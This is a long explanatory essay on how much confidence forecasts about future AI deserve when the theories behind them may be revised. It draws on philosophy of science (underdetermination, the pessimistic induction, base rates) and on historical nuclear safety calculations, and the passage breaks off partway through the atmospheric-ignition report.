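# How much confidence to place in forecasts about unprecedented AI systems when the theories behind them are likely to be revised

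## What it means to forecast a system that does not yet exist

A forecast about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) predicts what a system that nobody has built will be able to do, when it will arrive, how it will behave or what damage it will cause. Governments and companies use such forecasts to draft regulation and to decide how much to spend on safety. The theories behind these forecasts are young, and nobody can test them on the system itself until it exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners do not even share standards for what counts as evidence. Anyone who relies on such a forecast should expect the theory behind it to be revised, quite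 possibly before the forecast date arrives.

### Two senses of "unprecedented"

An unprecedented event can have a familiar mechanism. If astronomers found an asteroid the size of the Moon on course for Earth, physicists could predict much about the collision, even though no one has ever seen one like it, because they know from other observations what large, fast objects do to whatever they hit. They can also estimate how often large impacts happen. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can model how frequency falls as the energy of impact rises and extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen.

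An AI far stronger than any existing one is harder to forecast than an unprecedented asteroid strike, because experts dispute the mechanism itself. The essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* rests on this contrast. It argues that people who disagree about an AI catastrophe have different models of what causes what, rather than different estimates of some quantity in a shared model. One commenter objected that if intelligent aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could foresee one from physics, people today could surely foresee a lot about AI from what they know of algorithms, economics and geopolitics. The author accepted the asteroid case but rejected the parallel, because other observations had already settled how impacts work and nothing comparable has settled how a much stronger AI would act.

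The commenter still has a point, because researchers can study parts of the mechanism now, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of precedent "a matter of degree, not kind". The size of the disputed part depends greatly on what one is forecasting.

### Capability, date, behaviour and catastrophe

Forecasts of *capability*, or what a system will be able to do, have the most evidence behind them. Researchers can measure both test scores and training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for the leading models has grown four to six times each year since 2010. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Forecasts of scores can be checked within months or a few years, so forecasters build up a track record. The weakest step is inferring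 ability from scores. When researchers hid some of MMLU's answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing ones correctly 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have been trained on the questions.

Forecasts of *date* usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The evidence comes from expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from compute. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour, a closely related milestone, was 2116. No AGI forecast had come due when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so nobody could check these forecasts against outcomes. They rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a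 robust signal and particular dates as a poor one. They also note that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives and may well err together, so even the general movement deserves some caution.

Evidence about *behaviour*, including misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend), comes from tests of models that already exist. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why laboratory tests of a model are unlikely to show how it will behave elsewhere. Developers create a model by running an optimisation procedure that fits billions of numbers to data. They do not design its internal parts as engineers design an aircraft's, so they have no blueprint from which to derive what the model will do in a new setting. The tests are an even weaker guide to a future model, because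 the system will differ as well as the setting.

A forecast of *catastrophe* needs some view on all of these and an account of how people would respond. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is fortunately little empirical evidence to go on. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help much. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the count would probably be very low and would describe present technology rather than the technology that worries people. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that the standard mathematical account assigns probabilities to outcomes one can specify, but nobody has yet imagined some of the harms in question.

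### Credence, calibration and evidence

A system that does not yet exist has no past cases to count, so the probability in a forecast about it is a credence, or degree of belief. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes such probabilities as statements about an assessor's beliefs given the available knowledge, and recommends comparing them with coins and dice. A forecaster who gives a one-in-six chance that a company will release a model by June is as confident of the release as of rolling a four with a fair die.

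One test of a forecaster's credences is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 80 per cent to each of fifty events and forty happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only thirty happen, the forecaster was overconfident, because the events happened 60 per cent of the time. A single event shows almost nothing about calibration, since an event given 20 per cent should still happen one time in five. Calibration is even harder to test when the probabilities are small. If a forecaster correctly gives 1 per cent to each of a hundred independent events, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none happens. A record of no events therefore barely distinguishes this forecaster from one who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anybody can demonstrate skill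 at forecasting rare disasters.

Bayes' rule states how a credence should move when evidence comes in. Its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two theories before the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them after it. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. For example, under one theory, AI ability keeps growing as developers add compute ("growth"), and under another it soon levels off ("plateau"). Someone who gives growth 25 per cent and plateau 75 per cent starts with odds of 1 to 3. A larger model then beats its predecessor by a wide margin. If that result was 80 per cent likely under growth and 20 per cent likely under plateau, the ratio is 4, the odds become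 4 to 3, and the credence in growth rises to about 57 per cent. If the model also writes fluent letters, which was 95 per cent likely under both theories, the ratio for that evidence is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 3.

The essay on non-canonical probabilities holds that nearly all evidence about AI catastrophe fits theories that predict disaster just as well as theories that don't. For example, another year without disaster is equally consistent with disaster coming later and with it never coming. This seems right about uneventful years, but it is too strong as a claim about evidence in general. Theories of AI often differ over what present models will do, and wherever they differ, a test can separate them. The essay responds that theories are modular, so someone can attach either a safe or a disastrous ending to whichever account best fits today's models. That is logically true, but it doesn't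 show that both endings would be equally reasonable.

The 57 per cent is also conditional on either growth or plateau being true. A careful forecaster reserves some probability for the catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories stated so far is right. Bayes' rule is hard to apply to the catch-all, because nobody can say how probable the evidence would be if an unstated theory were true.

### Theories that fit the same evidence

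Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits two or more theories that disagree about something else. In the classic treatment, published in 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis has observable consequences only when combined with assumptions about instruments, surroundings and much else. Scientists therefore test a hypothesis and these assumptions together, and a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again kept the theory and postulated another planet,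 Vulcan, but it did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's general relativity eventually replaced.

AI forecasts also depend on several assumptions at once. Someone who predicts next year's score on a test assumes that compute will grow at a certain rate, that ability rises with compute, and that the test measures that ability. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong, and even a correct prediction may be the result of two errors that cancelled out.

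The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further in 1951. He pictured all of a person's beliefs as one web that touches experience only at its edges, and held that we can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others, if necessary by pleading hallucination or revising the laws of logic. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, replied that this may describe what people are psychologically able to do, but that nobody had shown it to be *reasonable* to keep any belief against any evidence. The encyclopedia argues that this reply is a little quick, because Quine counts the standards of reasonableness as part of the web too. Laudan's distinction is still useful for judging forecasts. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of creationists who say that God made a young Earth look old. Their account can match every observation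 that geologists make, but hardly anyone concludes that the observations support it as well as they support the geologists' account. Similarly, if someone adds a prediction of disaster or safety to a theory of present AI, the prediction's compatibility with what we have observed is not enough reason to believe it.

Reasonable theories can still part company, and curve fitting shows how. Suppose a measure of AI ability stands at 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years 0, 1, 2 and 3. One curve through these points doubles every year:

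y = 2^x

Another is a cubic:

y = (x³ + 5x + 6) / 6

Both curves pass exactly through all four points. They give 16 and 15 for year 4, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide, but 1,024 and 176 for year 10. The encyclopedia warns that scientists rarely choose fundamental theories by fitting curves, so the analogy proves little about science in general. It is more relevant to AI forecasting, where extending a fitted trend is one of the main methods. For instance, Sarma and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

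By year 6 the two curves stand at 64 and 42, so a measurement will probably tell them apart. Philosophers call this milder kind of underdetermination transient, because later evidence removes it. Other cases are permanent. For example, no observation could ever show whether Newton's universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at constant speed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has defended a position in between, in which evidence eliminates old rivals but new ones keep turning up. These include unconceived alternatives, which are theories that would have fitted the earlier evidence as well as the accepted one but that nobody had thought of. Most disagreements about future AI look transient, since building the system would settle many of them, but someone who has to decide in year 3 what to do about year 10 must do so without that evidence.

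### Reference classes

Forecasters can also estimate a probability without a theory, by counting how often something happened in similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks up how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those drivers are a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. But every case belongs to many classes, and choosing among them is the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which could be classed as a negotiation failure, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face a version of this problem. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools applied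 to large data sets can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case.

Forecasts about advanced AI depend heavily on the choice of reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several candidate classes and worked out what each would imply about human extinction over fifty years.

| Reference class | Weighted average | An objection to it |
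|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae | 0.005% | AI can act as an agent, so it may do more damage than an accident |
| Harm from AI systems to date | 0.07% | The extrapolation is hard to defend |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 3.9% | No invention has caused extinction, so the starting assumption drives the result |
| Species that met a far more capable newcomer | 6.7% | Extinction in nature may have different causes |

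The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within a class, the estimate depends heavily on how the cases are counted. For past inventions, Freitas-Groff used a common statistical prior that is equivalent to having already seen half a disaster and half a non-disaster. After n harmless inventions, it gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next will be a disaster. The same history would give 5 per cent if counted as nine broad categories of invention, and 0.5 per cent if counted as ninety-nine individual inventions.

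Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these reference classes is relevant to the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff responds to the complaint that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", with each side arguing for the class it prefers, by saying that the spread across classes at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a fair defence of the exercise as a starting point, but it doesn't settle which class to use, and any argument for choosing one will draw on a theory of what advanced AI is like.

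Forecasts about a system that does not yet exist depend on theories that may be revised. Many successful scientific theories have turned out to be false, and some philosophers infer that today's probably are too, an argument called the pessimistic induction. This argument alone doesn't settle how confident to be in a particular forecast. Astronomers used Newton's theory, which was false, to predict both Neptune and a planet that did not exist. A nineteenth-century astronomer who knew that physicists would one day replace the theory would still not have known which of the two predictions to distrust. People who forecast AI are in much the same position. If they expect others to revise the theory they are using, should that lower their confidence in a forecast, raise it, or leave it unchanged?

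## Laudan's list of abandoned theories and the argument from past error

Philosophers who accept the pessimistic induction think forecasters should lower their confidence. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan 1981) gives the best-known evidence for the induction, a list of twelve theories that scientists accepted, used successfully and later abandoned. Laudan was arguing against scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories shows them to be at least roughly true. Anyone who trusts a forecast because its theory has worked so far makes the same inference from success to truth, so the objections to realism apply to forecasts too.

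### The realism that Laudan attacked

Realists rely mainly on the no-miracles argument, named after the philosopher Hilary Putnam's remark that only realism avoids making the success of science a miracle. For example, if microbes didn't cause infectious diseases, it would be an astonishing coincidence that these diseases had behaved on countless occasions exactly as though microbes did, so it is easier to believe that the germ theory is true.

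Laudan combined the claims of Putnam and several other realists into a position he called convergent realism. On this view, theories in mature sciences are typically close to the truth, and newer ones are closer than older ones. The central terms of these theories *refer*, meaning they name things that exist, as "atom" does and "phlogiston" does not. Each new theory also preserves the old one as a limiting case, as Einstein's mechanics gives nearly the same answers as Newton's for objects that move far more slowly than light. Convergent realists hold that these claims best explain why science works.

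Laudan called a theory successful if it had explained a variety of things, applied broadly and led to predictions that observers confirmed. He thought a much stricter standard would not help realists, because most of science would fail it, leaving them little success to explain.

Many theories met this standard even though their central terms named nothing. Laudan listed the crystalline spheres of astronomy, circular inertia in mechanics, the bodily humours of medicine, vital forces and spontaneous generation in the life sciences, catastrophist geology with its universal flood, the effluvial theory of static electricity, the vibratory theory of heat, and the electromagnetic and optical ethers. The other two theories on his list were based on phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Chemists as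 able as Lavoisier used caloric to explain how heat spreads.

The optical ether is probably the hardest case for a realist. Nineteenth-century physicists took light to be a wave in this invisible medium and used it to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel's version implied that there would be a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which experimenters then looked for and found. James Clerk Maxwell, who developed the electromagnetic theory of light, remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists have since concluded that there is no ether. Conversely, atoms do exist, but eighteenth-century atomic theories did so badly that most chemists gave them up.

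Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we still think refer to real things, one could find "half a dozen" successful ones whose terms mostly do not. He introduced this estimate with "I daresay" and had not counted, though later writers often treat it as a statistic, six false theories in every seven.

### From the list to a conclusion

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out Laudan's argument in steps. It begins by assuming the realist's view and ends by contradicting it:

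1. Suppose that success is a reliable test of a theory's truth.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they differ from today's in significant ways.
4. Many of those past theories were also successful.
5. So success is not a reliable test of truth.

Saatsi points out that this conclusion would hold even if every current theory were true, because it denies only that their success shows them to be true. Concluding that a particular current theory is probably false requires three more assumptions: that most successful theories, past and present together, are false; that today's theories do not differ from the old ones in any observable way that bears on their truth; and that there is no other reliable sign of truth. People usually mean this longer argument when they speak of the pessimistic induction, and anyone who wants to discount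 a forecast on historical grounds needs it. Most realists attack the second assumption.

Even the longer argument does not show that scientists will replace a theory soon. Saatsi illustrates this point, which comes from the philosopher Marc Lange, with a ten-member company board that has changed its membership 240 times in ten years. A new member might infer that most of the board will be gone within a year, but all the changes may have taken place in one seat while the other nine members stayed throughout. Saatsi thinks Laudan escapes this objection because he made no claim about replacement. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, also notes that Laudan's examples come from physics, chemistry, astronomy, geology and other fields, so theory change was not confined to one field.

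A forecaster needs to know whether a theory of AI is likely to be revised or replaced before 2035. That depends on how quickly theories of AI change, which nobody can learn from the history of the caloric theory of heat.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a different argument from history in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often reach a theory by ruling out all but one of the explanations they can think of, which works only if the true explanation is among them. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their successors came to accept, and he infers that scientists today probably have such "unconceived alternatives" too. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes this argument as a version of underdetermination combined with a historical argument of the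 same form as the pessimistic induction.

Stanford's cases include Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which he examines in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this account, a mother's nose helps to cause her daughter's nose. Stanford argues that Darwin overlooked a whole class of explanations in which the two noses are similar because they grew from the same inherited material, a common cause, and the mother's nose contributes nothing to the daughter's. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton soon proposed a theory of this kind, and modern genetics has the same structure.

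Both accounts predict that children will resemble their parents, so breeding records of ordinary resemblance could not have shown which was right. They differ on whether children can inherit changes that a parent acquires during life. If a blacksmith builds up his arms, gemmules from the enlarged muscles could pass the change to his children, whereas inherited material that the muscles did not affect could not. Someone who had only Darwin's theory might have predicted ordinary family resemblance well and still have been wrong about whether the blacksmith's children could inherit his enlarged muscles.

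Stanford's argument is a bigger problem for forecasts than Laudan's list is, because it casts doubt on the predictions themselves. A forecaster can reply to Laudan that false theories often predict well, and that nobody needs to believe in the ether to calculate a reflection. That reply doesn't answer Stanford. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, reads him as allowing belief in some predictions from theories in unsettled fields, but not in many others, especially predictions about new kinds of phenomena. A forecast about an AI system unlike any that exists is a prediction of that kind. It is also likely to be overconfident if the forecaster has divided all the probability among known theories and left none for the catch-all hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has thought of. The argument doesn't show which way to move the forecast, though,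 because such a theory could imply that a disaster is more likely or less likely.

Stanford's main cases are the theories of heredity proposed by Darwin, Galton and the biologist August Weismann. They all come from one field within a few decades, which is a small sample for generalising about science. Darwin also called his theory a "provisional hypothesis", so its failure hardly shows that a well-established theory is likely to fall. Both points reassure chemists more than people who forecast AI, because someone who studies how advanced AI would behave is closer to Darwin's position than to a modern chemist's. They have some striking facts to explain and a few candidate explanations, but they cannot observe the underlying mechanism.

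### Why the proportion of true theories matters

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that Laudan's examples do not support his conclusion. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain the objection with a medical test. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease, and that the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Of every thousand people tested, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so a positive result means about a 2 per cent chance of disease. Although the test is accurate, the disease is so rare that false positives outnumber real cases. The base rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring the proportion of people who have the disease, which is called the base rate.

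Lewis makes the same point about theories. If true theories were rare in the past, most successful theories would have been false even if success had been a good test of truth. Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 theories, and that 95 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones succeed. The share of successful theories that are false then depends on how many of the thousand were true:

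| True theories in 1,000 | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16 | 98 | 86% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |

Success is an equally good test of truth in every row. The top row still reproduces Laudan's ratio of six to one, so his guess, even if right, does not prove that success is a poor guide to truth. A realist can say that true theories were scarce in 1750 and are common now.

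Saatsi replies that nobody can say which unsuccessful false theories belong in the thousand. It might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything a journal has published. The choice changes how good the test looks. If someone adds to the middle row 9,000 worthless theories that all fail, the share of false theories that succeed drops from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and success looks like an excellent test. But the share of successful theories that are false, which is the figure a forecaster needs, stays at 49 per cent.

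Magnus and Callender think the realists' no-miracles argument commits the same fallacy, because it infers truth from success without establishing how common true theories are. They add that if we could count the true theories independently, we would need neither argument. Some realists reject this charge. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only a restricted group of well-established theories, so the proportion of truths among current theories in general is irrelevant. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge wrongly treats a theory as a random draw from a population. Dyck (2023), however, examines one defence of the realist argument in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* and concludes that the prospects for a purely probabilistic version are dim.

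The dispute about science as a whole matters less for a young field like the study of advanced AI. Lewis defends today's physics against Laudan's list by supposing that true theories were scarce in the past, when the sciences were young. If early theories in a field are mostly false, then theories of AI belong in the table's upper rows, and nobody can yet call them well established. Success is probably also a worse test of truth for these theories, because theories that disagree about future systems can often account for the same behaviour in present ones. If 30 per cent of false theories succeeded instead of 10 per cent, and 100 in 1,000 theories were true, then 74 per cent of the successful ones would be false. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for theories of AI.

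Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about all of science with "retail" arguments about particular things. In retail cases, scientists can often find the base rates they need. When physicists announced the discovery of the W particle, for example, they had to show that other collisions were not producing the same traces. They could calculate how often that would happen using independently tested theories of those other collisions. A forecaster defending a theory of AI needs similar evidence of how often the observed behaviour would appear if the theory were false.

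### Mature fields and new predictions

Realists can also make the test stricter by counting a theory as successful only if it belongs to a mature science or has predicted something new. This is sensible, because a stricter test can lower the share of successful theories that are false. Suppose that 100 theories in 1,000 are true, and that a stricter test passes only 60 per cent of the true ones but just 2 per cent of the false ones. Then 60 true theories and 18 false ones pass, and the false share of successful theories falls from 49 to 23 per cent.

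Laudan had two objections to the appeal to maturity. First, some realists define a mature science as one in which each theory preserves its predecessor as a limiting case, which makes it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories. Second, if physics is a mature science, as Putnam said, then a mature science produced the ether theories of the nineteenth century. The demand for new predictions doesn't exclude these theories either, because Fresnel's bright spot was a surprising prediction that came true. So fewer false theories pass a stricter test, but some still do.

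The study of AI behaviour is not yet a mature science by any ordinary standard, but it can meet the demand for new predictions well before it matures. Developers release new models every few months, and a theorist can publish a prediction about the next one before anybody has tested it. A theory that repeatedly made correct predictions where its rivals predicted something else would deserve more confidence than one that had only explained known results. How much of that confidence should extend to a far stronger system is a separate question, because Darwin's theory of heredity could have passed any number of tests on family resemblance and still been wrong about whether a blacksmith's children inherit the strength he gained from his work.

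### What survives when scientists revise a theory

A forecaster may not need the whole theory to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks whether scientists abandon theories as a block or whether some parts are more likely to survive than others. Many realists now defend only the parts that survive, and they call this survival retention. The philosopher John Worrall gave the best-known example in 1989, from the same ether theory that Laudan used against realism.

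In the 1820s, Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light polarised at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, the size of the ratio between the two waves' amplitudes is:

reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. If the light arrives at 30 degrees, ordinary glass bends it to about 19.5 degrees, and the ratio is about 0.24. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 6 per cent of the light.

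Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in an elastic ether. In Maxwell's theory, as physicists now understand it, light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields and needs no medium. But Fresnel's equation also follows from Maxwell's theory, and physicists still use it. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, meaning the mathematical relations between quantities. His position, called structural realism, is that we should believe the equations of our best theories but stay cautious about what they describe.

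The distinction is useful for judging predictions drawn from the same theory. A nineteenth-century engineer who used Fresnel's equation, which survived, to predict the reflection from a new kind of lens would have been right. A physicist who relied on the ether, which did not survive, would have expected the Earth's motion through it to affect measurements of light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for that effect in 1887 and did not find it.

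Laudan had already argued that retention is much less common than realists suppose. Copernicus did not keep all the key mechanisms of Ptolemy's astronomy, and Newton kept few of Descartes's laws. The wave theory of light did without the mechanisms of the earlier particle theory, and Laudan knew of nobody who had criticised it for that. He also insisted that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if everything the old theory describes has a place in the new one. Relativity has no ether, so no special case of relativity can include the old claims about the ether's density. Worrall can accept this point, because he does not claim that Fresnel's account of the ether survived. But Laudan also held that scientists sometimes lose confirmed predictions and observable laws when they change theories, which is a problem for anyone who expects the equations always to survive.

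Forecasters also have the problem that the parts of a theory that survive revision are easiest to identify afterwards. According to *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science*, a theory's success can show at most that a hypothesis is partly true, and scientists may learn that some part was inessential only when later research refutes it. For example, Maxwell thought the best-confirmed thing in physics was the ether, which physicists later abandoned.

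People can often tell which parts of a theory they have tested directly, so the problem of hindsight is less severe than it sounds. Fresnel's contemporaries could measure reflections at many angles whether or not they believed in the ether, while their evidence for the ether was indirect. A forecaster can likewise check whether a prediction relies on a relation that researchers have measured or on a proposed explanation for it. Scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and training data, are equations that might survive a change of theory. Theories about what aims an advanced AI would have are mostly verbal, so there is no equation for a later theory to keep.

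### The growth of science

Fahrbach's reply to Laudan starts from the amount of scientific work that people have done. The number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If output has doubled n times since some date, the share of all work done since that date is:

share = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

The last two doublings account for 75 per cent of all scientific work, and the last three for 87.5 per cent. Fahrbach estimates that at least 95 per cent of all scientific work dates from after 1915, and at least 80 per cent from after 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so all his examples come from the first 5 per cent of scientific work. Fahrbach concludes that they are not a representative sample.

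Fahrbach supports this with a calculation based on theories of light. They changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about three million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. Scientists now publish over six million articles a year, so if theories still changed at that rate, there would be a revolution every other month. Instead, the most successful theories have been stable for 50 to 80 years. His examples include evolution, the periodic table and the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease. Every chemical reaction studied could in principle expose an error in the periodic table, and chemists have studied an enormous number.

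The obvious objection is that people could have made this argument at any time. With a doubling time of 20 years, a physicist in 1900 could have said that scientists had done 80 per cent of their work since about 1854 and dismissed earlier failures as unrepresentative, even though relativity and quantum theory were only a few years away. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, calls the realist's reply a tacit appeal to epistemic privilege, meaning that it assumes, without showing, that our period is special.

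Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, answers that the physicist of 1900 would have been relying on much less successful theories, because today's best theories have made far more correct predictions, and better ones, than any theory since refuted. This is persuasive for the periodic table but less so as a general rule, because Fahrbach admits that he has no precise measure of success and has yet to establish how closely success is related to the number of articles. He also leaves fundamental physics off his list of stable theories.

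On this argument, a theory deserves more confidence if it has had many chances to fail and has not. Rapid growth in a field is no substitute for those chances. If the literature on AI behaviour doubled every two years, 80 per cent of it would be less than five years old, so a theory could remain stable through most of the field's research and still be only a few years old. Much of that research would also concern models that developers had since replaced.

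Fahrbach makes an exception for fields with weaker evidence. He cites a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies, each of which had reported that a treatment worked. Later studies of similar or better quality contradicted 16 per cent of them and found weaker effects in another 16 per cent. He does not class the result of one study among the most successful theories, however often it is cited. Findings about AI behaviour that rest on one experiment with a few models are more like these clinical studies than the periodic table, and a failure rate of about a third may be a better starting point for them than Laudan's six in seven.

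### Claims that will last

In *What is future-proof science*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) proposes that an individual claim is future-proof, meaning scientists will never overturn it, if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* explains that such agreement arises only when the evidence is massive, so an outsider can use that agreement as a proxy for evidence that would take decades to assess.

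Classical physics looks like a counterexample, since nineteenth-century physicists were very confident of claims that turned out to be false. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts*, replies that their community was too uniform to qualify, being a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He adds that he can make his conditions as strict as he likes, because they are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. That is logically fair, but it weakens the historical record as evidence, because a perfect score is less impressive once the period with the most famous failures is excluded, and because large, diverse scientific communities have not existed for long.

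Vickers's examples are more convincing than his rule. They include "Smoking causes cancer" and the claim that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. At a philosophy of science conference in 2023, he asked the audience whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Over 95 per cent agreed, including many who did not consider themselves realists. He explains that one can word a claim so that it survives any likely change in the details. For example, researchers may revise their account of how smoking causes cancer many times without casting doubt on the claim that it does.

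No forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, or of what it will do, has close to 95 per cent agreement among experts. Such a forecast can be true without meeting Vickers's conditions, but we need some other reason to be confident in it.

Careful wording can protect some claims about AI from changes in theory. "Developers will sometimes build systems that behave in ways they did not intend" would hold up under almost any new theory of why this happens. But a government deciding what to spend on safety also needs to know how often this will happen, how soon, and how much damage it will do, and each of those details makes the forecast depend more on a theory that may change.

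## Nuclear tests and a particle collider: safety calculations without precedent

In three well-documented cases, physicists had to predict the result of an experiment that nobody had tried, when a bad enough mistake could have killed people. They asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, how powerful a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would be, and whether a particle collider could create something that would destroy the Earth. All three experiments went ahead. The atmosphere did not ignite and the collider did not destroy the Earth, but Castle Bravo was about twice as powerful as its designers expected. The physicists who got Castle Bravo wrong worked at the same laboratory as those who got the atmosphere right, and used the same kind of theory. Comparing these calculations helps to explain which predictions can still be right when the theory behind them contains a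 mistake.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Atomic bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, but only at very high temperatures, because nuclei repel each other. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) recounts that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested a fission bomb might be hot enough to fuse the hydrogen in air and water. If the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to fuse it too, it could spread through the whole atmosphere.

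LA-602, a report from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, set out the case against a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an unpublished report in 1943, and several physicists had argued before Trinity that ignition was impossible, though historians do not know how closely their reasoning matched LA-602. By the time LA-602 was written, several fission bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, so as a prediction it mattered mainly for hydrogen bombs, which nobody had yet built.

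The three physicists reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from reactions faster than it loses energy. They compared the two rates using a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

If the factor is above 1, the region cools and the fire goes out.

To estimate the gains, they concentrated on nitrogen, because the other common nuclei in air are more stable and would yield little energy. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every collision energetic enough to bring two nuclei into contact would cause a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), near the top of the range for the reactions they considered. They described this as a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". Against these gains, hot electrons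 lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent.

The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken all the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material. Even then, the electrons in such a large fireball would have lost more energy by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering.

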